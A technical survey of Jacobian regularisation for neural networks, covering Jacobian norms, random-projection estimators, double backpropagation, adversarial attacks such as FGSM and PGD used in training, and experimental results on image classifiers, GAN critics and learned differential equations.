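# Estimating Jacobian norms with directional derivatives and attack steps to regularise neural networks

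## The Jacobian, its norms and the tools for probing it

Jacobian regularisation trains neural networks so that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and a norm of that matrix summarises the network's sensitivity in a single number. The method adds this number, or an estimate of it, to the loss that training minimises. Researchers first used it in 1991 to help networks generalise to new data. Much of the later interest comes from the security problem that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it.

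For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the Jacobian has about 150 million entries per photograph, far too many to compute at every training step. A single probe, which measures how fast the output or the training loss changes along one chosen direction in input space, takes much less computation.

### From inputs to logits

A neural network classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score per class. These scores, f(x), are called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average loss.

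An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, almost imperceptibly, to make the network err. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, stress that the network often makes these errors with high confidence. Random noise of similar size does much less harm, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

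For a function of one variable, the derivative predicts the effect of a small step: f(x + v) is close to f(x) + f′(x)v. A network has many inputs and many outputs, so it has one derivative for each pair. The Jacobian J(x) collects them, with a row for each logit and a column for each input, and the same prediction, the start of a Taylor expansion, becomes

f(x + v) = f(x) + Jv + terms that shrink like the square of the step.

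For small enough steps the remaining terms hardly matter, and Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) conclude in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that J then governs how stable the prediction is. How small the steps must be depends on the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it is a linear function plus a constant. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the expansion is exact while x and x + v are in the same region. J changes when the step crosses into another region.

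A small example will serve throughout. Take a network with three inputs and two logits, whose Jacobian at some x is

```
J = | 3  0  0 |
    | 0  1  0 |
```

A step v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) changes the logits by Jv = (3v₁, v₂). Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the first logit by 0.3. The third input has no first-order effect.

### Measuring the size of a Jacobian

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here the squares add up to 10, so the norm is √10, about 3.16. Its square is proportional to the expected squared response to a random direction, so the norm reflects average sensitivity.

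The spectral norm is the greatest output change per unit of input change, both measured by Euclidean length. In the example it is 3, and the direction (1, 0, 0) attains it. A matrix maps the ball of input changes of length at most 1 onto an ellipsoid of output changes, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values, here 3 and 1. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. The two norms can therefore rank networks differently. A second network with singular values √5 and √5 would have the same squared Frobenius norm, 10, but a spectral norm of 2.24. The two networks are equally sensitive on average, but an attacker who can choose the direction can change the first network's output more with an input change of the same length.

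Even so, a small Frobenius norm gives some protection against the worst direction, since the spectral norm can never exceed it. Jakubovitz and Giryes use the Frobenius norm to bound the distance from x to the boundary between two classes. To first order, this distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their rows of J. That length is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm, so the distance is at least the gap divided by √2 times the Frobenius norm. Suppose the first logit in the example leads by 2. The rows differ by (3, −1, 0), which has length √10, so the boundary is about 0.63 away, while the lower bound is 0.45. The bound holds only for the linearised network, and the real boundary may be closer if the slope steepens along the way.

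Euclidean length is only one way to measure a change. Attackers of image classifiers often work under a limit on each pixel separately, which is a limit on the maximum norm, the largest absolute entry of the change. Another option is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values. The (p,q) operator norm covers all such choices: it is the greatest output change, measured in the q-norm, that an input change of p-norm 1 can cause in the linearised network. The spectral norm is the (2,2) case. For the example matrix the values are:

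| Input change measured in | Output in 1-norm | Output in 2-norm | Output in maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2-norm | √10 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum norm | 4 | √10 | 3 |

The entry 4 comes from v = (1, 1, 0), which moves both inputs by the full allowance and changes the logits by 3 and 1. One can read off every value for a matrix this small, and some cases have simple formulas even for large matrices. With Euclidean inputs and the maximum norm on outputs, for example, the answer is the length of the longest row. But Roth and colleagues list three of the nine cases, the ones with entries above 3, as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves them efficiently in general. One of these pairs the per-pixel limit with Euclidean output change, a natural choice for image attacks, so anyone who wants that norm has to approximate it.

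The choice of norm also matters as the number of outputs grows. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, note that the longest-row norm need not grow with the number of rows, whereas the Frobenius and spectral norms typically do. They estimate the longest-row norm without writing the matrix down, using only products of the matrix or its transpose with vectors. All the estimators of Jacobian norms depend on a similar shortcut.

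The dual norm of a vector z is its greatest inner product with any vector of norm at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, because the maximising vector points along z. For z = (3, −1, 0), this gives √10. If the maximum norm is limited instead, the greatest inner product is 4, attained by (1, −1, 0). Each entry of z contributes its absolute value, so the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. In general, the dual of the p-norm is the p′-norm, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. If z is the gradient of a function, its dual norm is the function's greatest rate of increase along a direction of unit norm.

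### The loss gradient is not the Jacobian

Attacks usually try to raise the loss, which is a single number. Its derivative with respect to the input is the loss gradient g(x), a vector with one entry per input. By the chain rule, g equals the transposed Jacobian times the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, work this out as

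g = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss gradient is thus one weighted combination of the rows of J, with weights that depend on what the network currently predicts.

In the example, suppose the first class is correct and the second has probability p₂. The weights are −p₂ and p₂, so g = p₂(−3, 1, 0). When the first logit leads by 2, p₂ is about 0.12 and g has length 0.38. If the lead grows to 6 and J stays the same, p₂ drops to 0.0025 and the length of g to 0.008. Some of that drop is justified, since the boundary is now three times as far away. But the loss gradient has shrunk by a factor of 48 with no change in J, so a short loss gradient can mean either that the network is insensitive to its input or only that it is confident.

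A single combination can also hide sensitivity through cancellation. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on training image generators against a critic network with many logits, discusses a penalty on the gradient of the average logit. If the rows of J sum to zero, that penalty vanishes however sensitive the individual logits are. For example, with rows (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), changing the first input moves each logit by three times as much but leaves their average unchanged. The cross-entropy gradient g can also miss sensitivity, because its weights p − y always sum to zero. If both rows were (3, 0, 0), g would be zero. This is harmless for classification, since both logits would change by the same amount and the probabilities would stay the same.

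### Probing without building the matrix

The directional derivative of f along v is the rate at which the outputs change as x moves in the direction v. It equals Jv, the Jacobian-vector product (JVP), which *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) explains in the same terms. A program can compute Jv without forming J. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, describe the procedure for a network built as a chain of layers, whose Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. The program starts with x and v. At each layer, it computes the layer's output and applies the layer's derivative to the current direction. It ends with f(x) and Jv. This procedure is called forward-mode differentiation.

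A vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, takes a list of weights u, one per logit, and returns uᵀJ, the gradient of the weighted sum of logits. The program first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values, then carries u backwards through the layers. This is reverse-mode differentiation, and backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, is an example of it. The loss gradient is the VJP with u = p − y.

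Blondel and Roulet estimate that either product takes roughly twice as much computation as evaluating f, if applying a layer's derivative takes about as much as evaluating the layer. Forward mode uses less memory because it can discard each layer's values once the next layer is done. Reverse mode has to keep them until the backward pass uses them, so its memory use grows with depth.

For the example matrix, a JVP with v = (1, 0, 0) returns the first column, (3, 0), and a VJP with u = (0, 1) returns the second row, (0, 1, 0). *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes how to recover a whole Jacobian this way, using one JVP per input to get the columns or one VJP per output to get the rows. The small network needs three JVPs or two VJPs. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has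 150,528 numbers, so the full Jacobian takes 1,000 backward passes or about 150,000 forward-mode passes for each image. The backward passes can share one forward run, which saves nearly half the work of 1,000 separate VJPs, but all 1,000 backward passes are still needed.

The third tool needs no differentiation. A finite difference evaluates the network at two points and divides the change by the distance h between them:

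(f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h, for v of unit length.

Suppose the first logit of the example is 3x₁ + x₁² near x₁ = 0, where its slope is 3. A forward difference along the first input estimates the slope as 3.1 with h = 0.1 and as 4 with h = 1. This gap from the true slope, called truncation error, shrinks in proportion to h. But a computer also rounds the numbers it stores, and dividing by a very small h magnifies the rounding error, so an intermediate step works best. A central difference, which steps to both sides of x and divides by 2h, cancels the leading truncation error and here returns exactly 3.

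Blondel and Roulet remark that machine learning seldom uses finite differences, because the number of evaluations grows with the number of inputs. This rules them out for computing a whole gradient, but the objection doesn't apply to a single probe, which takes two evaluations whatever the dimension. Training has usually computed one of these, f(x), already.

### From a measurement to a penalty

To use sensitivity in training, one adds it to the loss:

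total = loss + λ × (squared norm of J or of g),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then needs the derivative of this total with respect to the weights. The penalty is already a derivative with respect to the input, so its own derivative is a mixed second derivative, first in the input and then in the weights.

One unit is enough to show this. Let f(x) = aσ(wx), where σ is the unit's activation function and a and w are weights. The slope in x is awσ′(wx), and its derivative with respect to w is

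aσ′(wx) + awxσ″(wx).

The second term involves the curvature of σ, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. The first term remains, so a penalty on the slope still trains the weights, but it does not train the biases, the constants that a network adds before each activation. Varga and colleagues note this, as well as the jumps in the penalty wherever a unit switches on or off, and report no optimisation problems that they could trace to those jumps.

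The technique for computing such derivatives is double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced it in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, adding a term that depends on the Jacobian to the ordinary training error. They wanted a character-recognition network to give nearly the same output when a character changes slightly, and expected such a network to do better on characters it had not seen. Security was not a motive. Their penalty is the squared length of the loss gradient, and their loss is a squared error, whereas later work mostly uses cross-entropy. According to Varga and colleagues, slow hardware and the need to derive the formulas by hand limited Drucker and Le Cun's experiments to networks with two hidden layers.

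One forward pass gives the loss, and a backward pass down to the input gives g and so the penalty. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats these two passes together as a network of twice the depth, and ordinary backpropagation through that network gives the weight derivatives. Etmann counts the expensive layer operations. With L layers, a plain training step takes 2L − 1 of them, double backpropagation on the loss gradient takes 4L − 1, and the exact Frobenius penalty, which repeats most of the work for each of C classes, takes 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1). For ten layers and ten classes, the counts are 19, 39 and 309. With 1,000 classes, the last count exceeds 29,000. For ReLU networks, Etmann found a way to save almost a third of the work, but the computation still grows linearly with the number of classes.

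Penalties on a single product avoid that growth. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, gave a general method for penalties on Jv or on Jᵀu. It finds the exact weight derivatives with a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient, and includes double backpropagation as a special case. Software now automates the derivations, and *Chainer* (2019), which describes the deep learning framework of that name, lists backpropagation through a gradient computation as a major feature of modern frameworks. Finite differences avoid second derivatives if the direction v is treated as fixed. The penalty then depends only on the network's outputs at two inputs, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it.

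### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest attack that uses the loss gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, credit it to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014. It moves every input entry by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient:

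x′ = x + ε sign(g).

In the example, g points along (−3, 1, 0), so FGSM lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε. The first logit falls by 3ε and the second rises by ε, so the gap between them shrinks by 4ε. The factor of 4 is the L1 norm of (−3, 1, 0), which is the dual of the maximum norm that limits the step, so an FGSM step can also be used to estimate a norm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same idea in several smaller steps, often starting from a random point within distance ε of x. Each step recomputes the loss gradient at the current point and moves a little way in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. If the new point is more than ε from x, PGD projects it back to the nearest point within that distance. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each entry. Because PGD increases the loss, some papers, including Roth and colleagues',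 call it projected gradient ascent. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD follow a curved loss, whereas FGSM uses a single linear approximation.

Adversarial training applies such attacks to the current network on each batch, within a fixed radius ε. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs, often together with the loss on the originals. Ross and Doshi-Velez average the two losses and treat the FGSM perturbation as a constant when they update the weights. This avoids the second derivatives that would arise if the update accounted for how the attack depends on the weights. With PGD, the attack itself adds most of the computation because every step requires another forward and backward pass.

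### In which direction, and how far

An FGSM step and a finite-difference probe both move the input along some direction and compare the network's behaviour before and after. They differ only in the direction and length of the step, so a designer of a sensitivity penalty has to choose both.

The step length matters because a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), a paper on networks that learn to solve equations, distinguishes two measures of robustness: an operator norm, defined in the limit as the step size approaches zero, and the greatest increase in loss within a region of fixed size. These can differ greatly when a network is flat at every training point but steep a short distance away. A penalty on derivatives at the training points is then close to zero, yet an attack of ordinary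 size still succeeds. A long step can detect the steep part, but it no longer estimates a Jacobian norm.

These choices lead to four approaches. The first measures derivatives in random directions, which estimates the Frobenius norm. The second computes the loss gradient with one backward pass and probes along the gradient or its signs. The third repeats attack steps until they converge on the direction of greatest response, which approximates the spectral norm or another operator norm. The fourth searches as an attack does, perturbs the input by the full attack radius and penalises the resulting change, whether or not the network is approximately linear over that distance.

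## Probing in random directions

To probe in a random direction, a program draws a vector, measures how fast the logits change along it and squares the result. With suitable scaling, this square equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on average. The method needs neither a label nor an attack. Because the program draws a new vector at every training step, a network cannot lower the penalty by becoming flat along a few fixed directions.

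A penalty on average sensitivity also limits sensitivity in the worst-case direction, which an attacker would look for, because the spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm. The penalty has the strongest effect on the directions an attacker would pick. Each singular value σ adds σ² to the penalty, and the derivative of σ² is 2σ, so for the example matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, the penalty's gradient is three times as large for the larger one. Unlike a penalty on the loss gradient, it does not shrink merely because the network becomes more confident.

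### The identity behind the estimate

Let u be a random vector with one entry per input. Suppose that each entry has mean square 1 and that the product of any two different entries averages zero, which in matrix form is E[uuᵀ] = I. Independent standard normal (Gaussian) entries satisfy this condition, and so do independent random signs, +1 or −1. The squared length of Ju is

|Ju|² = uᵀJᵀJu = the sum over all i and j of (JᵀJ)ᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ.

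On averaging, the terms with i ≠ j vanish and each uᵢ² becomes 1, so only the diagonal of JᵀJ remains. Its ith entry is the squared length of the ith column of J. Hence

E|Ju|² = ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ stands for the Frobenius norm. For the example matrix, Ju = (3u₁, u₂), and its squared length 9u₁² + u₂² averages 10, as it should. The identity carries the name of Hutchinson, who published it in 1989 as a way to estimate the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries when fitting smooth curves to data.

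In this input-side form, a program can compute Ju with one JVP or approximate it with a finite difference between f(x + hu) and f(x). The output-side form draws a vector w with one entry per logit and computes Jᵀw with one VJP. The same argument, applied to rows instead of columns, gives E|Jᵀw|² = ‖J‖².

Most implementations use the output side, largely because Jᵀw is the gradient of a single number, the weighted sum of logits w·f(x). Any deep learning library can compute that gradient with its standard gradient function and then differentiate the result again. Varga and colleagues print a three-line version. The output space is also much smaller. The input side has one advantage, which is that a finite difference can replace the derivative. This doesn't work on the output side because no shift of the input produces Jᵀw.

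Hoffman and colleagues divide each Gaussian vector by its length, so their probe v is a unit vector. The squares of its C entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/C. The squared length of Jᵀv therefore averages ‖J‖²/C and must be multiplied by C to estimate ‖J‖². They include this factor in their statement of the identity and in their algorithm, but omit it from their formula for averaging several probes. For the example matrix, that formula would converge to 5 instead of 10. A larger λ makes up for the omission in a single task. But with 1,000 classes the penalty would be 1,000 times weaker than intended, and a λ tuned on ten classes would not carry over.

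### How noisy one probe is

A single estimate can be far off even when the average is correct. For a Gaussian probe, the square of each entry has variance 2, so 9u₁² + u₂² has variance 2 × (81 + 1) = 164. The standard deviation is about 12.8, which is more than the mean of 10.

A unit vector on the output side, v = (cos θ, sin θ), does better. The estimate is then 2(9cos²θ + sin²θ) = 10 + 8cos 2θ, which lies between 2 and 18 and has a standard deviation of 5.7. Random signs do better still, since w = (±1, ±1) gives Jᵀw = (±3, ±1, 0) and the estimate is exactly 10 on every draw.

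That last result depends on the matrix. *ROAD* proves that the error of a sign probe comes entirely from inner products between different rows of J, so it disappears when the rows are perpendicular, as they are in the example. Gaussian probes have a second source of error because the squares of their entries also fluctuate. The table compares the example with a matrix that has the same Frobenius norm but two identical rows, (√5, 0, 0). The last line shows a probe that picks one logit at random and doubles its squared gradient.

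| Output-side probe | Standard deviation, example matrix | Standard deviation, identical rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| Unit vector, times C | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Random signs | 0 | 10 |
| One random logit, times C | 8 | 0 |

No probe is best in both columns. For unit vectors, though, Hoffman and colleagues show that the variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the squared mean for any network. The standard deviation therefore never exceeds about 1.41 times the mean, however many classes there are. The variance reaches this limit when J has a single non-zero singular value, and is zero when all C singular values are equal.

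Training averages the penalty over a batch of inputs, each with its own probe, so independent errors partly cancel. If 100 inputs all had the example Jacobian, the standard deviation of the batch average would be 1.28 with Gaussian probes and 0.57 with unit vectors. In the least favourable case for unit vectors, with equal norms across the batch, it would be about 14% of the mean. Using several probes per input reduces the error further, if the program squares each product before averaging. If it averages the P vectors first, the result is too small by a factor of P.

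Training uses the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. *ROAD* shows that, for random signs, this derivative is also correct on average, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps, much as the errors from sampling small batches do. However, the 14% figure does not apply to this derivative. Experiments are needed to determine whether one probe is enough for training.

### Noise as a derivative penalty

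The link between random perturbations and derivatives is older than any of these estimators. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that adding a little random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as adding a derivative penalty to the loss. For a squared-error loss the argument is short. Let ε be noise with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², and expand f(x + ε) to second order. Averaged over the noise, the loss becomes

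E|f(x + ε) − y|² ≈ |f(x) − y|² + σ²‖J‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·Δf(x),

where y is the target and Δf(x) holds, for each output, the sum of its second derivatives in the separate inputs. The middle term is Hutchinson's identity again, with the noise variance in the role of λ. The last term can have either sign. But once the network outputs the mean of the targets at each x, the error f(x) − y averages zero and the term drops out.

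Comparing the noisy output with the clean output rather than the target removes that term. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) build a training method called GrokAlign on such a penalty, the average of |f(x + ε) − f(x)|²/σ², which tends to ‖J‖² as the noise shrinks. They also explain what noise adds to ordinary training. In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = Jx. Suppose the example matrix is the Jacobian at x = (0, 2, 0). The output is (0, 2), and the entry 3 contributes nothing to it, so reducing the 3 would not lower the ordinary loss at that point. Noise of 0.1 in the first input moves the first logit by 0.3, so the loss on the noisy input does depend on the 3.

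Walker and colleagues then ask which Jacobian gives the lowest training loss under a limit on its Frobenius norm and on the network's local constant term. If the network can adjust its loss at each training point independently, the rows of the optimal Jacobian are all multiples of the input x. Such a matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and a penalty on the average over directions gives a tight bound on the worst direction.

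The experiments on GrokAlign measure how quickly networks generalise, not how well they resist attack. They use tasks on which networks "grok", that is, fit the training data early and generalise only much later. Over ten random starts, the penalty cut the mean time to generalise from 2,070 to 329 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from 265 to 166 epochs on modular addition.

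### Random projections and the exact penalty

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian as a defence against attacks. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the pair did not implement this because of the computation it required, and instead penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately. That constraint is stricter than necessary, since a large derivative in one layer does no harm if later layers cancel it.

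Varga and colleagues removed the obstacle in 2017 with a Gaussian probe on the output side. They called the method Spectral Regularization, or SpectReg, but the name is misleading because the penalty is an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, as their proof shows. One probe does give a lower bound on the spectral norm, since the length of Jᵀv can never exceed that norm for a unit vector v, but the bound is often loose. In the example, the length varies between 1 and 3, with a root mean square of 2.24, while the spectral norm is 3.

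They were interested in accuracy, especially with little data. Over ten randomly chosen training sets of 2,000 MNIST images, mean test accuracy was 97.79% with the random projection and 97.76% with the exact Frobenius penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. An exact penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities, after softmax, did slightly worse at 97.63%, which supports measuring sensitivity at the logits. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the random penalty raised accuracy from 55.63% to 59.24%. With the full training set and the usual random shifts and flips of the images, the gain disappeared. In single runs, accuracy was 93.74% with the best setting of λ and 93.71% without the penalty, and every larger λ gave lower accuracy than no penalty.

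Varga and colleagues also considered whether a network might become flat at the training points but stay steep between them. They trained a small network on 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x). As λ grew, the fitted function became smoother everywhere, not only near the samples, and at the best λ the test error fell by a factor of ten. To check that the network could represent a function with flat steps at the samples, they trained it on a second dataset in which every sample had a copy 0.001 away with the same value, and it fitted the steps. The network could therefore have satisfied the penalty by becoming flat only near the samples, but gradient descent did not find that solution. This is encouraging, but the curve has only one input, and the experiment did not search for places where the fitted function was steep.

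Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the penalty against attacks in 2018, using the exact norm rather than an estimate. They trained a network normally, then added the penalty in a second phase. On MNIST, this gave better accuracy and robustness than applying the penalty from the start. The exact penalty needs a separate gradient for every class, although they describe the additional work as one extra backpropagation step.

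Their main test is DeepFool, an attack that treats the class boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The score is the length of the change divided by the length of the input, averaged over test images:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.012 |
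| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.012 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.034 |
| Both | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.060 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty nearly tripled the size of the change DeepFool needed to alter the network's prediction, and combining it with adversarial training increased that size fivefold. The penalised networks also kept more of their accuracy under FGSM. Against an attack that alters one pixel at a time, the penalty did best on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST a penalty on the loss gradient did better. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the norm, since the Frobenius penalty suits changes of small Euclidean length and this attack limits the number of pixels changed.

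They also measured the Jacobian away from the original images. On MNIST, the penalty reduced its average norm by a factor of 4.4 at the test images and by a factor of 3.4 at the versions altered by DeepFool. The penalty therefore had a flattening effect some way beyond the data, though the effect weakened with distance. The adversarial training in these comparisons is a fairly weak baseline because it uses one-step FGSM examples, so the results do not show how the penalty compares with training on strong, iterative attacks.

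### One probe at larger scale

In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues combined the two lines of work, using the random projection of Varga's group with unit vectors and testing the method against attacks. On MNIST they used a small convolutional network, batches of 100 images and λ = 0.01, with an extra factor of one half in front of the penalty. They compared the method with weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The CIFAR-10 figures come from an appendix, where they reused the MNIST settings without tuning.

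| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the Jacobian norm falls by a factor of 30 with no change in accuracy. Weight decay alone achieves much of that reduction, bringing the norm to 4.6, and the Jacobian penalty then lowers it by another factor of four. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout improves accuracy there but raises the norm, so good accuracy on clean images does not require a small Jacobian.

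Hoffman and colleagues tested whether one probe is enough by training the MNIST network with one random projection, with three, and with the exact norm. Over five runs each, the curves for test accuracy and for the Jacobian norm almost coincide throughout training. This is the best direct evidence that the noise in a single probe hardly matters, but it comes from a problem with ten classes and a batch of 100. The upper bound on the relative error barely rises with more classes, so there is reason to expect the same result on larger problems, but Hoffman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with 1,000 classes.

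They measure robustness by plotting accuracy against the size of the disturbance. Under random noise on MNIST, the Jacobian penalty beat weight decay and dropout. Under PGD, with steps of 1/255 and a limit of 32/255 per pixel, it beat adversarial training, and combining the two did better still. The ranking was the same under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that causes an error.

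The adversarial training baseline was again weak, because it trained on much smaller attacks than those in the test. It used FGSM with a random step of at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the PGD attacks in the test had a limit of 32/255, or about 0.125, which is more than twelve times as large.

An appendix adds FGSM and compares how large a change each method needs to fool a network. Carlini-Wagner needed the smallest change, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise. The order was the same for undefended networks and for networks trained with both the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. FGSM and PGD can therefore overstate the distance to the nearest boundary. Because the defended networks had both defences, the comparison does not show how much the penalty itself contributes against FGSM. Hoffman and colleagues also varied λ and found they could typically double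 the distance to an error before accuracy on clean images fell much.

In the CIFAR-10 appendix, the gains against noise and Carlini-Wagner persist in both networks tested. When the penalty is combined with adversarial training, the results under PGD are mixed at large disturbances. For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, once for each of four values of λ, including zero. The penalty improved accuracy under PGD and Carlini-Wagner but had no visible effect under random noise, which is odd for a penalty on average sensitivity. They suggest that the network may already resist random noise without the penalty, but leave the question open.

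### Critics with many outputs

Recent work applies the same estimator to problems unrelated to attacks. *ROAD* penalises the critic, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Penalising the critic's input gradient on real images is a common way to stabilise such training. This critic returns many logits per image, for different positions and levels of detail, and the usual shortcut is to penalise the gradient of their average.

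That shortcut misses gradients that cancel, and a short calculation shows how much. Write gᵢ for the gradient of logit i and ḡ for the mean of the n gradients. Then

average of |gᵢ|² = |ḡ|² + average of |gᵢ − ḡ|².

The shortcut penalises only the first term on the right. In the example matrix, the rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have squared lengths 9 and 1, which average 5. Their mean, (1.5, 0.5, 0), has squared length 2.5, so the shortcut leaves out half of the sensitivity. The critic's loss acts on each logit separately, so the unpenalised part still affects training.

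*ROAD* solves this by weighting the logits by random signs before adding them up. One backward pass then gives an unbiased estimate of the whole left-hand side, with the same amount of computation as the shortcut. The penalty uses one probe per real image and applies only at every sixteenth update of the critic, at sixteen times the strength. It improved the generator's FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images for which lower is better, from 12.08 to 11.03. It beat the shortcut at every strength tested. A noise-based approximation developed for video models needs less computation but did worse than either, at 14.49.

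### Learned equations of motion

A neural differential equation is a network that predicts how fast the state of a physical system changes. A numerical solver then adds up those changes to produce a trajectory. Small errors compound along the way. If the network's error never exceeds e and its Jacobian never has a spectral norm above L, the distance from the true trajectory after time t is at most

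e(exp(Lt) − 1)/L.

At t = 10, this is about 22,000 times e for L = 1 and about 295 times e for L = 0.5. Training on long trajectories limits the errors but requires backpropagation through every solver step. In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) train on short segments and add a Jacobian penalty.

Their penalty pushes the network's Jacobian towards that of the true equations, rather than towards zero. They apply Hutchinson's estimator to the difference between the two Jacobians, using ten Gaussian directions. The input and output are both rates or states of the same system and have the same size, so probing from the output side loses its usual advantage, and they use JVPs. When the true equations are unknown, they use finite differences between successive states of a recorded trajectory instead.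 This version probes only along the trajectory, so it does not estimate a Frobenius norm.

They tested both versions on two orbiting bodies, a rotating rigid body and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front. The table gives the squared trajectory error on test runs several times longer than the training trajectories:

| System | Short segments | Longer segments | Short, random probes | Short, probes along the path |
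|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodies | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.017 | 0.010 | 264 |
| Rigid body | 14,100 | 1.62 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.91 | 850,000 | 3.59 |

Random probes match or beat training on longer segments for the first two systems. For the third, they only delay the divergence. Its true Jacobian is very large compared with that of a neural network, which makes λ hard to tune. Probes along the path do well on the third system, but on the rigid body they sometimes produced trajectories that collapsed.

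In a follow-up, Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, relate such penalties to training on extra points between the recorded states. Let F be the true rate of change and E(x) the network's error at x. At a point a little further along the path, x + γF(x), the error is approximately

E(x) + γJ_E(x)F(x),

where J_E is the Jacobian of the error. Fitting the extra points therefore also corrects the Jacobian along the direction of motion. It is Bishop's argument with a chosen direction in place of noise.

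Janvier and Meunier also tried the ordinary penalty, which shrinks the network's Jacobian, using ten random probes to estimate its norm. A classifier's output should stay the same under most small changes to its input, but a chaotic system amplifies small differences, and an accurate model has to amplify them too. Shrinking the Jacobian works against this amplification, and they argue that training on noisy samples does too, because it teaches the model to pull neighbouring states together. In their tests the penalty stabilised the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky model, though other penalties did better. On the rigid body it was the worst of all the methods they compared.

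## Probing along the loss gradient

Random probes measure sensitivity in every direction, including many that an attacker would never choose. Attacks such as FGSM follow the loss gradient g, so a defence against them can penalise the size of g and ignore the rest of the Jacobian.

The loss is a single number, so one backward pass computes its full gradient g with respect to the input, without sampling error. The first-order change in the loss from any step v is then g·v. A random direction captures little of the slope, because (g·v)² averages |g|²/N when v is a random unit vector in N dimensions. For a 224×224 RGB image from ImageNet, N is 150,528, so the average is 1/150,528 of the squared slope along g.

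The penalty shrinks with g as the network becomes confident of the correct class. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, count this as an advantage because the penalty does not over-regularise where the network is doing well. It is also the approach's main weakness, because a confident network can still have a large Jacobian.

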